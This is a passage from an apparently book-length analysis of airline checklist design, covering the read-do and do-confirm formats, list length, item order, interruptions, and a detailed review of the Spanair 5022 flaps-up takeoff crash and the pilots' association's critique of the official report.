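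Some emergencies leave no time to find the right checklist page. Pilots then immediately carry out a few "memory items" and confirm them from the checklist afterwards, which amounts to a short do-confirm procedure within a read-do list. According to PRISM, an emergency typically has one to three of these items, and the trend is towards fewer.

There are good reasons to keep the number of memory items small. Pilots in the study *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* said that having to act from memory implied urgency. People are less accurate when they hurry, and they consider less information under stress. A pilot who reads the first step has a moment to consider whether it applies.

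Degani and Wiener found that many airlines also used read-do for some routine work. These airlines mostly relied on do-confirm but used read-do for Engine Start, After Takeoff and Secure, the checklist for leaving the aircraft parked. Read-do probably suits an engine start because the crew must do the steps in order and watch how the engine responds to each one. The case for using it after takeoff is weaker. The Republic crew overlooked the fuel pumps during the climb, and the After Takeoff checklist was the Helios crew's last scheduled chance to catch the incorrect pressurization setting.

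Pilots new to an aircraft also have reason to read each item before doing it, since they have no reliable flow yet. An article in the magazine *Flying* accepts do-lists for training but recommends that most experienced pilots use a list to verify what they did from memory. It argues that manufacturers' step-by-step lists are often so detailed that experienced pilots are less likely to use them when time is short.

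### The case for each format

The main argument for read-do is that pilots do not have to remember what comes next. If the list is complete and they finish it, they will reach every item in the intended order. The format's weakness is that they get only one chance at each item. Degani and Wiener add that most airline do-lists are long and slow, and that a crew can easily miss an item without noticing once something interrupts the sequence.

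Do-confirm gives pilots a second chance to catch missed steps, and the list can be shorter because it does not have to contain every step. However, the airline has to trust pilots' memory for the steps left off and persuade them to keep making a second check that rarely finds anything.

Not all pilots accept that do-confirm is better for routine work. Albright (2018) argues in *Checklist Philosophy* that in the Gulfstream G-IV a flow is slower and less accurate than challenge-do-verify, and that challenge-do-verify would have saved the seven people who died at Bedford. A crew that read and carried out each item would have released the gust lock, but so would a crew that confirmed its flow with a checklist. The Bedford pilots apparently ran no checklist in either format, so the accident is weak evidence for either one over the other.

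No published experiment appears to have compared read-do with do-confirm on normal airline checklists. Dismukes and Berman wrote in 2010 that checklists had developed largely by trial and error, and that few studies had tested the assumptions behind them.

The closest aviation experiment is in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), where crews handled an engine shutdown in a simulator, some from memory and some from a checklist. The results suggested that asking crews to perform steps from memory discourages them from gathering information and can lead to dangerous errors. This supports reading the checklist before acting when something has failed, but it is weaker evidence about routine flows, which pilots practise on every flight and then confirm with a checklist.

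Medical studies come closer to a direct comparison, but none is conclusive. In *A simulation-based randomized trial of ABCDE style cognitive aid*, ambulance teams given a checklist could use it as they liked. Three-quarters did the work first and then verified it, while 15 percent used a "challenge-response" style, apparently meaning read-do. The two groups' average performance scores, 38.5 and 40.8, did not differ significantly. The trial randomized who received a checklist but not how they used it, and the second group had so few teams that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

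Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, varied when experts used a list. Fifteen heart specialists first interpreted 12 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) without a checklist and averaged 1.58 errors on each. They then reviewed six of the recordings without a list and the other six with a five-step list. They corrected 2 percent of their errors without the list and 19 percent with it, and the recordings reviewed with the list still had an average of 1.21 errors. Finally, they used the list from the start on six new recordings and averaged 1.08 errors on each.

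The last result is weak evidence for read-do, because the recordings were different and the specialists always did that part last. They also used the list both to interpret the recordings and to verify their answers, so they were not following a pure read-do procedure. The difference between reviewing with and without a list is more informative, and suggests that a pilot who repeats the flow from memory may gain little from the second look. Even with the list, however, the specialists left about four-fifths of their own errors uncorrected. Pilots should do better, because reading a flap indicator takes less judgement than interpreting a difficult recording, but nobody seems to have measured how much better.

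## How many items and which ones

A do-confirm list does not have to contain every step, so the airline can choose which settings the crew will confirm. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have never agreed on how to choose.

Degani and Wiener described two positions in 1990. One side reasons like a systems engineer and holds that a checklist meant to verify that the aircraft is set up correctly should cover every setting involved. The other side expects a crew that faces a long list many times a day to rush it, cut it down to the items it thinks important, or stop reading it, leaving even the killer items unchecked. This side would therefore list only the items whose omission would directly harm the flight.

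Some people wanted the shoulder harness on the checklist as a critical item. Others replied that pilots fasten it automatically and that forgetting it is very unlikely to lead directly to an accident. The two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether such a small risk justifies including it.

How long a checklist should be also depends on the kind of flying. Long-haul pilots go through the normal checklists only once or twice a day, and the ones Degani and Wiener interviewed objected less to long checklists. Over an ocean they have few places to divert to, so a check on the ground may be their last chance to find a fault while it is still easy to deal with.

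US regulations require a checklist to include every item that the crew needs to check for safety, but they do not define which items those are. An FAA inspector assigned to each airline approves its checklists. In 1990 the FAA had no internal guidelines on checklist design for these inspectors, so they could accept or reject a list based on their own views of what checklists are for.

### Boeing's rule and what airlines made of it

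In its 1985 flight manual for the 757, Boeing limited the normal checklist to steps whose omission would have "a direct and adverse impact on normal operation", and left out anything that the aircraft's computer already brought to the crew's attention. The Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade group, recommended almost the same rule a year later.

Airlines flying the 757 nevertheless ended up with very different lists. Degani and Wiener compared two of these lists, counting the items from Engine Start through Before Takeoff and excluding those for special equipment. One airline had 13 items and the other had 50. Degani and Wiener attributed the difference to how much each airline trusted the computer. Boeing's wording probably left room for disagreement too, since "normal operation" covers more than safety, and a switch could qualify for the list even if forgetting it would only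 delay a flight.

Lists for older aircraft were longer still. One airline's DC-9-50 had 81 items for engine start, taxi and takeoff, and its pilots told Degani and Wiener they worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights. Some older types had as many as 76 items to check before engine start on the first flight of the day, and 37 at each stop after that.

Counting items is a rough way to compare lists, because one item can stand for many switches. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), an aviation trade press article, gives the example of the overhead panel, which on most modern aircraft stays dark when everything on it is set correctly. The checklist can then have the single item "overhead panel", which both pilots confirm by seeing that no lights are on.

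### How lists grow

Airlines keep changing a checklist for as long as they fly the aircraft, and they have more reasons to add items than to remove them. New equipment brings new items. An airline that wants its fleets to work alike may add an item to one aircraft's list because it matters on another. When managers are unsure whether to include an item, their legal department always advises including it.

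Managers also cannot directly check that a crew has set everything, so they have to trust the pilots' training and discipline. Degani and Wiener suspected that some airlines required very long lists mainly to reassure themselves. A short list is also hard to defend after an accident. Investigators can point to an item the airline left off, but they can seldom prove that a crew missed the flaps because the list was 30 items too long.

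One or two incidents can be enough to add an item. At one airline, the 757's no smoking sign came on automatically when the pilots lowered the landing gear, and the flight attendants took this as their signal to prepare the cabin for landing. Twice, the aircraft landed with attendants still standing in the aisle. The airline's FAA inspector then required the pilots to operate the sign by hand and added it to the Before Landing checklist. Boeing had automated the sign to reduce the crew's work at a busy time, but the requirement gave the airline's 757 crews an extra task and an extra checklist item on every approach.

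Degani and Wiener wrote that the checklist can become a "dumping site" for problems of this kind and for discipline problems. Adding an item lets a manager show the regulator that the airline has dealt with a problem. But each minor item makes the whole list seem less important to pilots, which can create worse problems than the one the item was meant to solve. In their first design guideline, Degani and Wiener advise airlines to make every effort not to use the checklist to resolve discipline problems. Pilots who are careless about existing items are unlikely to take more care over a new one.

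Changing a checklist frequently can also do harm. Air New Orleans revised the normal checklist for its newly acquired BAe Jetstream 31s seven times between January and May 1987. One of the aircraft crashed that May after its crew took off without setting the engine speed levers correctly. The NTSB thought the revisions might have confused crews. The Before Takeoff checklist included the levers, so the mistake was not due to a missing item.

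Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the associated checklist. Adding items would not have helped those crews, who needed to use the checklist they had.

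At least one airline, which flew mainly short routes, instead cut the number of items on the checklists for its older 737s by applying the 757's minimal approach. Degani and Wiener gave no results and noted that the success of a minimal list is difficult to measure in daily operation. Removing items can also be dangerous. For example, a change to the MD-82 checklist before the Detroit crash took "Flaps" off the Before Takeoff list, even though the item is important by any standard.

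### The arithmetic of a long list

The nuclear-plant rates of 0.01 omissions per item without check-off and 0.003 with it give a rough idea of how omissions add up. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated them for long written procedures. Suppose that each omission is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of omitting one item, the chance of completing all *n* items is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and so:

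chance of at least one omission = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each item independently has a 1 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one of the DC-9-50's 81 items without check-off is 1 − 0.99⁸¹, or about 56 percent. The chance is much lower for the two 757 lists.

| Items on the list | Without check-off | With check-off |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 14% |
| 81 | 56% | 22% |

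These percentages alone are not a strong argument for short lists. Suppose an airline cuts its list from 81 items to 13. With the long list and no check-off, the crew omits an average of 0.8 items per flight and checks the other 80. With the short list, it checks nearly all of the 13, but the other 68 settings never get a second look. The chance of overlooking the flaps is 1 in 100 on either list, unless crews read each item more reliably when there are fewer of them.

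Swain and Guttmann assumed that people are less likely to omit a given item when the list is short. For procedures with more than ten items, they put the probability of omitting an item at 0.01 without check-off and 0.003 with it. For shorter procedures, they used 0.003 and 0.001. The airline with 13 items had divided them among several task-checklists, each of which probably had ten or fewer. At the lower rates, its crews would omit something on about 4 percent of flights without check-off, rather than 12 percent, and would overlook the flaps about a third as often as a crew with a long list.

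The handbook simplifies list length into two brackets, with a cut-off at ten items. Taken literally, this implies that the chance of an omission, without check-off, jumps from 3 percent for a ten-item list to 10 percent for one with 11. People's attention presumably declines more gradually than that.

### Why these are not cockpit rates

The handbook's figures describe people doing maintenance, tests and calibration in a power plant, where the written procedure mostly tells them what to do next. A do-confirm crew is looking for mistakes in work it has already done, with a second pilot listening. The handbook's estimates for inspection rounds are closer to this. An inspector who ticks off each item while looking at it misses about one wrong setting in 100, while one who looks at several items and then ticks them all off misses about one in ten. If pilots are anything like plant inspectors,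 a list long enough to make them hurry could lead them to miss far more errors than the table suggests.

The estimates are loose even for power plants. For long lists without check-off, Swain and Guttmann put the probability of omitting any one item between 0.005 and 0.05. Over 81 items, the chance of at least one omission would then be between 33 and 98 percent. They considered their figures adequate for judging the relative merits of procedures and for rough comparisons among plants. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since based a newer method on a collection of human-error data.

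Omissions in a cockpit are not independent either. A distracted crew can miss several items together, or a whole task-checklist, as the crew at Detroit did. For a given average number of omissions per flight, this clustering means that fewer flights have any omissions, but those that do have more.

The observations by Dismukes and Berman suggest that 0.01 is too high for airline crews. At the airline with 197 items per flight, that rate would mean about two omissions per flight. If the other two airlines' lists were about as long, Berman should have seen around 118 omissions on his 60 flights. He recorded 194 checklist deviations in all, 48 of which were skipped flows. The other 146 included late starts and lists that nobody called for, so probably fewer than 118 were omitted items. One observer could have missed some omissions, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

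The most serious limitation is that the rates assume people use the procedure correctly. Swain and Guttmann estimated separately how often people do not use one at all: 5 percent of the time in control rooms and 30 percent in maintenance. They said that no objective data supported these numbers, which came from their own experience. Still, the control-room figure is useful for seeing which kind of failure matters more. If a crew ignores its checklist on 5 percent of flights and overlooks the flaps 1 percent of the time when it does read the list, the flaps go unchecked on about 6 percent of flights:

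0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

Reducing the reading error to 0.003 would lower the total only to 5.3 percent, while halving the number of ignored checklists would lower it to 3.5 percent. These numbers are borrowed and could be quite wrong for airlines, but as long as crews abandon lists more often than they misread them, the best length depends mainly on what crews will keep using.

### What a short list costs

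A list can also be so short that pilots stop using the card. Degani watched six crews fly the 757 at an airline with a minimal checklist, and two of the crews did not run the flight-phase checklists on one leg. The card stayed in its slot from taxi to landing. Another copy was on the control column, but the pilots had covered it with an approach chart.

In both cases, the leg was short, came after a long one, and was the last of the day. The captain was the pilot monitoring, and the first officer said nothing about the missing checklists. Degani and Wiener thought all of this played a part, but they also thought such a short list encouraged the pilots to memorize it.

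Two crews are too few to establish a rate or to separate the effect of the short list from that of end-of-day fatigue. The observer could see that nobody used the card, but not whether the pilots reviewed any items mentally. Crew members can memorize long lists too. Degani and Wiener also saw a flight engineer on a Boeing 727 run the entire checklist for a trip from memory. The 757 flights do show that shortening a checklist does not guarantee that crews will read it. An airline that shortens its checklist to improve discipline should check whether crews still take out the card.

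A short list can also omit a setting that somebody has changed. Many airlines have used a full checklist for the first flight of the day and a shorter one for later stops, on the reasonable assumption that most controls are still where the crew left them. One captain told NASA that during a stop in Chicago, mechanics worked on a thrust reverser until 15 minutes before departure. They left all three engine start levers, which control the fuel supply, in the idle position instead of cut-off. The start levers were on the full checklist but not on the one for intermediate stops. Nobody noticed until an engine was starting, when its temperature peaked at or just below the permitted maximum.

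Degani and Wiener proposed letting the captain choose. If mechanics or anyone else has worked on the aircraft, the captain should consider what they may have moved and can call for the full list even at an intermediate stop. This seems better than making every crew check the start levers at every stop, but it relies on the captain knowing what the mechanics did and wanting to take the extra minutes.

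In *Checklists*, Pope (1991) described a similar practice in corporate flying, where the same pilots often fly together. Some operators ran the complete checklist on the first flight of the day and let the captain call for a "shortened checklist" on later legs. This can work if the operator decides in advance what the short version contains. If each captain decides, the list contains whatever that captain considers essential, and the colleagues who would need to object have grown used to it.

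### Dividing a long list

An airline that cannot shorten a list can still make it easier to follow. Degani and Wiener thought it "somewhat absurd" to have 76 items in one task-checklist, and in their seventh guideline they recommend dividing a long one into smaller task-checklists or groups of related items.

Within a single list, the designer groups the items by system, such as hydraulics, electrical and pressurization, and leaves a visible space between the groups on the card. The pilot then works through a few systems with a handful of items in each, and can more easily remember finishing the hydraulics than reaching item 31. The idea draws on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, plus or minus two, and observed that they can hold more by combining items into meaningful units.

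A pilot who reads from a card finishes each item before starting the next and does not have to hold seven items in mind. Miller's number therefore does not limit the length of such a list, though it is sometimes treated as a limit. The pilot does have to remember the place on the card, and grouping helps with that whether a group has five items or nine.

Splitting a list into separate task-checklists, unlike grouping its items, gives pilots more checklists to remember to start. An airline can cover the time from before engine start to takeoff with two task-checklists or with five. In the 2010 observations, pilots failed to call for about 2 percent of checklists. If those failures were independent, a crew with two checklists would fail to call for at least one on about 4 percent of flights, and a crew with five on about 10 percent. The other pilot usually spoke up, so crews would miss fewer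 checklists than these percentages imply. Even so, a split makes sense mainly where the new list has a clear cue of its own, such as the last engine starting.

Neither method makes the list quicker to read, so pilots may still be tempted to rush it. Degani and Wiener did not name a best length, and no study appears to have established one. Finding it would take more than a single simulator session, because pilots need weeks of routine flights to get bored with a long list or memorize a short one.

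## Item order and interruptions: Spanair 5022

After choosing the items for a checklist, an airline has to put them in order. On a paper card, the order is the crew's only guide to how far they have got, so a poor order makes items easier to miss. Degani and Wiener describe several, often conflicting, considerations for choosing the order.

The aircraft's systems determine the order of some checklist items. A crew cannot check hydraulic pressure before someone has switched on the pumps, and the engine start fixes the sequence of many electrical, hydraulic and air-conditioning items. Items for altimeters, lights and speed settings can go almost anywhere on the checklist.

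The layout of the cockpit offers a natural order for some checklist items. Pilots carry out their flow panel by panel, so a checklist in the same order is easier to learn and spares them from looking back and forth. If the crew stops partway, a pilot who remembers reaching the bottom of the overhead panel also has a second clue to where they stopped on the checklist.

Some items depend on people outside the cockpit. If ground staff close the cargo doors just before engine start, there is no point in checking them during the preflight checklist. One crew at Denver reached the end of that list while still waiting for fuel. They carried on with their other duties, took off, and noticed about ten minutes later that nobody had fuelled the aircraft. According to their report to NASA, the fuel arrived after the preflight checklist on about three-quarters of the airline's departures from Denver,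 so crews routinely had to put the item off, though it was unusual for them to forget it.

### Killer items first

Degani and Wiener recommend, in their tenth guideline, listing the most critical items as close as possible to the beginning of a checklist. A captain usually calls for a checklist at a quiet moment. For the Taxi checklist, that might be when the aircraft is clear of obstacles, its systems are working and the crew knows the route. The crew will therefore almost certainly complete the first item. The later an item comes, the more time there has been for a radio call or a knock on the cockpit door to interrupt them.

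Suppose, for illustration, that each item carries a 2 percent chance of an interruption. The crew completes the first item uninterrupted 98 percent of the time, but reaches the end of the ninth uninterrupted only 83 percent of the time (0.98⁹). If the flaps move from ninth place to first, an interruption is more likely to make the crew miss a less important item instead, although interruptions are just as frequent.

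Degani and Wiener acknowledge that this guideline can conflict with their advice to follow the cockpit layout and the timing of outside events. They write that in most such cases the critical items "should take precedence". Taking an item out of panel order breaks the path that helps a crew find its place again, but this seems a minor drawback for one or two items. The checklist still has to follow the order in which the systems must come on.

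The argument is plausible, but it depends on how captains choose when to start the checklist, and Degani and Wiener did not count omissions by position on the list. Putting an item first also helps only if the crew starts the list. "Flaps" was already the first item on Northwest's Taxi checklist, but the crew at Detroit never began it.

### Checking early or late

Checking the flaps as late as possible, as the NTSB had asked in 1969, also makes sense because a late check covers any change of plan during taxi. Degani and Wiener found several checklists with the flaps and trim at the end of the Taxi or Before Takeoff list, probably for this reason. Some airlines had crews run the last list on the runway or just before entering it.

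The trouble with leaving items until just before takeoff is that the crew's other work also piles up then. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 after taking off with its flaps up. "Flaps" was in the last part of the Taxi checklist, after the start of the remaining engine. The pilots thought they were fourth in line when they began starting that engine. Within 15 seconds the controller cleared them onto the runway, and they hurried through the remaining items.

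A checklist done late can also distract pilots from steering. One captain told NASA that he and his first officer were both busy with the pre-takeoff items when he mistook the active runway for a taxiway. He braked just short of it, and another aircraft passed in front of them on its takeoff run. Degani and Wiener cite Monan (1979), who studied 169 distraction reports from airline crews and attributed 22 to checklists. In all 22, the crew had put the checklist ahead of air traffic control's requirements.

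Landing is different, because pilots can tell from the aircraft's speed, attitude and rate of descent whether the flaps are out. A search of NASA's voluntary reports from 1983 to 1989 found no airline or military transport crew that had landed without flaps, but many that had missed something else while running the Landing checklist just before touchdown. One airline did not let crews call that list complete until the flaps were fully down, which could be very late in the approach. Another let them call it complete once the first stage of the leading-edge flaps was out. The second rule gives some less assurance that the flaps are fully down, but pilots would probably notice if they weren't, and finishing the list earlier leaves them free to watch the approach.

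For takeoff, Degani and Wiener recommend checking one or two killer items twice. The crew sets and checks the flaps and trim early, while there is time to correct a mistake, and checks them again before takeoff. Their eleventh guideline limits this to critical items that might change because of new information, such as a change of runway. They warn against repeating much more than that. Airlines with long checklists already tended to duplicate items, and a crew that has to confirm everything twice may do it all less carefully.

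### How crews lose their place

A paper checklist looks the same whether the crew has finished four items or eight, so the pilot has to remember which item they reached. A radio call or a question from a flight attendant can easily make the pilot forget. Several airlines required the pilot to say "hold" and name the item when something interrupted the checklist, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did so. Linde and Goguen (1987), whom they cite, found the same in simulator sessions. Other airlines had no rule for interruptions.

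Crews forget a postponed item even more easily than they lose their place on the checklist, because they read on and nothing prompts them to return to it. Another crew stopped their Engine Start checklist to wait for fuel and missed the only reference to fuel on any of their lists. During taxi, the pilot who reported the incident glanced at the gauges and thought they looked "about right", and he realized the mistake at cruising altitude.

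Research on memory helps to explain such lapses. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes searched a random sample of 1,299 airline incident reports from 2001 and found 75 in which a pilot's memory had failed. In 74 of them, the pilot had forgotten to carry out an intended action, and in the other, the pilot had forgotten a piece of information. The reports were voluntary and the researchers sorted them by their own judgement, so the proportions may not hold for flying in general.

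In a practised sequence, each step prompts the next, which makes the routine reliable, but a step taken out of order loses its prompt. In 13 of the reports, crews landed without clearance, and in all but one of those they had forgotten to change to the tower's radio frequency. Approach controllers normally tell crews to switch immediately, but in these cases they typically told them to wait until a particular point on the approach. By then the crews were busy and nothing reminded them. Most noticed after landing, when they went to radio the ground controller. Nowinski and colleagues add that once crews are past the usual point for a task, they can confuse the current flight with the many others on which they had done it.

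### Ways of keeping the place

The simplest remedy is to start the list again after any interruption, as one US airline required. Crews then don't have to remember where they stopped, but Degani and Wiener thought this reasonable only for short lists, since few crews would willingly reread 50 items because of one radio call.

Pilots have also found ways to mark their place in a checklist. The most common one Degani and Wiener saw was sliding the left thumb down the card. This works for a moment, but the pilot has to keep holding the card, the lines are often too close together for a thumb to mark just one, and the method fails on a second column. Ticking off items with a grease pencil is awkward, especially at night. Some pilots wrote the interrupted item on a pad. Several Boeing 737 pilots at one airline pulled out the retractable compass to remind themselves that they were waiting for fuel.

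Such a reminder needs to be hard to overlook when the pilot has to act. Nowinski and colleagues mention pilots who put the checklist between the throttles, where they will find it before they can take off. A clock is less effective. One pilot started a clock to time the use of two fuel pumps, then got absorbed in discussing altitudes and looked up to find the tank empty. But even a good reminder works only if the crew knows it has left something unfinished.

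The completion call deals with a different uncertainty, whether the checklist is finished. Degani and Wiener's sixth guideline is to print the call as the last item. When the card did not include it, they often saw pilots skip or mumble the call, so the only signal was the card going back into its slot, which the other pilot could easily miss. In Chicago, a crew who were running late and had just arrived at the aircraft let a mechanic begin the pushback before they had finished the Before Start checklist. They found out when the mechanic had difficulty disconnecting the tow bar and asked about the hydraulic pressure. The mechanic could have been injured but was unhurt.

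A printed completion call adds one line to each list and takes a second to say. But pilots can say it from habit, so it does not prove that anyone checked the items above it.

### Two departures from Madrid

Spanair Flight 5022, an MD-82 bound for Gran Canaria, crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008 after taking off with its flaps and slats retracted. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died and 18 were seriously injured. The best account of what led to the crash is *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, the final report approved in 2011 by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC.

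The crew had prepared the same aircraft for the same flight about an hour earlier. They left the terminal shortly after 13:00, and the flight recorder shows the flaps at the planned 11 degrees throughout the taxi. At 13:24 the controller cleared them for takeoff. A minute and a half later they reported a "slight problem" and asked to leave the runway.

The problem was with a temperature probe on the outside of the aircraft. Its heater, which prevents icing in flight and should stay off on the ground, was running, and the probe was reading 104°C. The captain telephoned the airline's maintenance centre in Palma de Mallorca, which could not fix it, and then taxied back. The aircraft reached a remote stand at about 13:42 with its flaps still at 11 degrees.

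Technicians found that the rules allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater as long as nobody forecast icing, and they disconnected it. It was 30°C outside and hot in the cabin, and the captain remarked on the delay. The first officer was worried about the automatic throttle. It relies on the temperature reading to set takeoff power, and he doubted that it would work. He came back to the subject five times before takeoff.

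The flight recorder was off while the aircraft was parked. It started again at 14:14, as the crew released the parking brake, and showed the flaps at zero from then on. Much of the second departure repeated work the crew had already done that day. They requested engine start on the wrong radio frequency, apparently because they had not reset the radio since taxiing in. During the Before Start checklist, the captain answered several items before the first officer had read them out.

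### Where the flaps should have been set or checked

Spanair used do-confirm checklists, which the first officer read when the plane was on the ground. After engine start, the crew had three short lists to complete before takeoff, with nine, eight and six items. The last item on each gave them a reason to look at the flaps.

| Time | Checklist and item | What the crew should have done | What happened |
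|---|---|---|---|
| After 14:12 | After Start, item 9 of 9: flaps and slats | Set the lever, then check the lever, lights and indicator | The captain interrupted after item 8. Nobody set the flaps or read out the item. |
| From 14:15 | Taxi, item 8 of 8: takeoff briefing | Review the flaps, speeds and thrust | The recording contains no reply from the captain, and the investigators concluded that the crew skipped the briefing. |
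| After 14:22 | Takeoff Imminent, item 6 of 6: final items | Read the flap and slat indicators | The first officer said "eleven" with the flaps at zero. |

The captain interrupted the After Start list as the first officer was about to reach the flaps item, telling him to ask for permission to taxi. They then worked out the thrust and talked about the automatic throttle while they waited. The aircraft did not move until 14:14:33, so they probably had time to finish the list, which had one item left. Lacagnina (2012), in *Lift Deficit*, a retelling of the investigation for the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that they apparently never went back to it.

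The first officer may also have lacked his usual prompt to extend the flaps, a request from the captain. First officers had to wait until the ground staff were clear of the aircraft, and most Spanair pilots said that they then extended the flaps when the captain asked. Colleagues described this captain as one who did ask. The manual did not specify whether the first officer should wait for the request, and some pilots said that crews typically put the flaps off until later. This time the captain did not ask for them, and the first officer did not remind him.

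The fifth item on the Taxi checklist could also have alerted the crew that the slats were not set. It covered a system that adds thrust if an engine fails, and the system's green "ready" light does not come on unless the slats are set for takeoff. When the crew reached this item, the captain said they would try the automatic throttle and set the power by hand if it did not work. The investigators found no sign that the bulb had burned out, but they could not establish whether the light was on. If it was off, the crew either did not notice or did not connect it with the slats.

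The CIAIAC could not determine why the crew skipped the takeoff briefing. It suggested that the captain, short of time, saw no need to repeat the one he had given during the first taxi. That would have been understandable, but the first briefing described an aircraft with its flaps extended, and on the second taxi they were retracted.

### The last check

The first officer did say the final items. As the captain turned the aircraft onto the runway, the voice recorder picked up "final items, we have, sorry, eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed".

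According to the investigators, "eight" was the aircraft's centre of gravity and the first "eleven" was the flap setting, both as shown on the panel where the crew enters its planned takeoff values. The second "eleven" should have come from the flap indicator, which has two displays, fed by separate sensors on the two wings. For both to show 11 degrees with the flaps up, the sensors would have had to fail independently in exactly the same way. The flight recorder showed a flap angle of zero. The CIAIAC therefore concluded that the first officer had not really read the indicator, and attributed this to his expectation of what it would show.

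He may have actually read the first "eleven". If so, he had just seen the correct number on one panel when he needed it for the other, and he repeated the plan twice in a check that should have compared it with the aircraft. This is only an inference, since a recording can't show where he was looking.

The captain was supposed to supervise, but he was steering onto the runway and had to look outside. The manual also did not explain how to carry out the final items, and Spanair pilots told the investigators that the first officer recited them from memory without a reply from the captain. By Degani and Wiener's standards, Spanair was right to repeat the flaps check just before takeoff, but it scheduled the repeat for a moment when only one pilot could do it.

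The takeoff configuration warning did not sound, and the investigators could not establish why. The aircraft stalled as it left the ground, climbed to about 40 feet and came down beside the runway.

### The pilots' objections

In its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), COPAC, Spain's official association of commercial pilots, described the investigation's final report as inconsistent and of little value for preventing accidents. The reviewers criticized the report's text without access to the physical evidence, and did not claim to have made a new investigation.

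COPAC objects that the CIAIAC did not publish a transcript of the cockpit recording, which it considers essential for understanding the accident. The objection is fair where the missed checks are concerned, because the case that the last check was not a real one depends on ten words and their timing, and readers have to trust the investigators' choice of quotations. The account of the takeoff briefing is a small example of the problem. The factual chapter says only that the captain's reply could not be heard, while the analysis says that the crew did not do the briefing. The second statement is probably right, but a transcript would let readers check it.

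A transcript is unlikely to change the main finding, though, because the evidence for the flaps' position comes from the flight recorder and the wreckage. COPAC does not claim in its main objections that the crew set the flaps or checked them properly.

COPAC also rejects the simulator tests, which suggested that the aircraft might have stayed in the air if the pilots had kept the wings level and the nose lower. It points out that the MD-80 series is not certified to take off without flaps and slats, and that the crew had no training or procedure for it. That is a good reason not to blame the pilots for failing to recover, but it does not make the tests worthless, as COPAC claims it does. The CIAIAC did concede that the tests assumed ideal conditions and could not reproduce the rolling that occurs in a stall. In any case, the tests concern what happened after takeoff.

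The argument about the decision to fly is weaker. COPAC says that under Spanair's list of equipment that may be out of service, the captain could not ask for another aircraft once maintenance had approved this one. But the airline had already authorized a replacement in case the technicians grounded the aircraft, and the crew chose to wait for that decision. One of Spanair's maintenance manuals also gave the captain the right to insist on a repair.

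COPAC is more persuasive about the airline and the authorities. Spanair's programme for monitoring flight data was not fully working on its MD-80s, although the rules required one, and COPAC says that the regulator knew this and did nothing. Monitoring might have drawn attention to the probe, which had overheated on the ground five times in the previous two days, three times without the crew noticing. It would have been less useful for detecting poor checklist habits, because the data look normal when a first officer recites "eleven" without looking and the flaps are at 11.

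In June 2007 an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote without flaps or slats and, as in the Madrid crash, the takeoff warning did not sound. The crew kept control. The CIAIAC, which investigated both events, did not publish its findings on Lanzarote until October 2009, more than a year after the Madrid crash, and COPAC says nobody alerted other airlines in the meantime. MD-80 crews would at least have learned from a prompt alert that the warning could fail without any sign.

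Finally, COPAC argues that a working warning would have prevented the accident, and criticizes the investigators for not concluding this. It cites a study of NASA's incident reports in which every crew that heard the warning either stopped or corrected the flaps. Crews that ignored the warning and crashed would not have filed reports, so the study probably overstates how reliably crews respond, but COPAC is very likely right about this crew. The CIAIAC did list the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor, so the two disagree mostly about emphasis. Putting more emphasis on the warning would not improve the checklists.

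### Would another order have helped?

The CIAIAC criticized Spanair for putting the flaps last on the After Start list, contrary to the 1990 guidelines. Moving them to the top might not have helped much, because the ground staff would often still have been near the aircraft and the crew would have had to postpone the item and return to it. Putting the flaps last gave the ground staff more time to move away, but it also placed the item right next to the call for taxi clearance, which a captain in a hurry is keen to make.

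Boeing's own manual for the aircraft avoided this problem by making the flaps the first of 12 items on the Taxi checklist and requiring the crew to state the setting. The Spanair crew ran a Taxi checklist on the second departure, so with Boeing's order they would almost certainly have reached the flaps item. That would probably have been their best chance to find the mistake, several minutes before takeoff, but they might still have missed it, since the first officer later stated a setting without reading it.

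Boeing's version also had a weakness, since no later item covered the flaps. Northwest's checklists had the same weakness at Detroit, where the flaps were on only one list and the crew did not start it. Spanair's lists covered the flaps three times, but always at the end. Both designs failed as Degani and Wiener's guidelines would predict, which supports putting the flaps at the top of a list and repeating the item once before takeoff. Two accidents cannot show how much safer this combination is, and the repetition helps little unless both pilots are free to check the flaps.

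Better rules for interruptions might also have helped. Restarting the nine-item After Start list would have been practical while the crew waited for clearance. Spanair's manual told pilots to leave an unfinished checklist somewhere conspicuous, but it gave no instructions for a crew that returns to the stand and begins again. The manual also required a spoken completion call, but the cockpit card did not include one. A line reading "checklist completed" just below "flaps" might have prompted the first officer to go back to the flaps item.

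After the accident, Spanair printed a completion item at the end of every list and added a flap check to the Taxi checklist, as item 7. Boeing had begun reviewing its checklists in 2007, after another takeoff with the flaps and slats retracted. Shortly after the Madrid crash, it added a second flap check for the MD-80, as the third item on the Before Takeoff list.

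## Reading an item aloud and answering it: Delta 1141

Adding a second flap check, as Spanair and Boeing did after the Madrid crash, helps only if somebody looks at the flaps when the item comes up. Airlines rely on challenge and response to make that happen. One pilot reads the item from the card. Both pilots then look at the control or its indicator, the other pilot states what it shows, and the reader confirms the answer.

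Looking is the step that finds mistakes, and it is the only silent one. Degani and Wiener suggested calling this method "challenge-verification-response" because the usual name leaves that step out. If a crew stops looking but keeps saying the same words in the same order, the checklist will still sound properly run.

### How each step wears away

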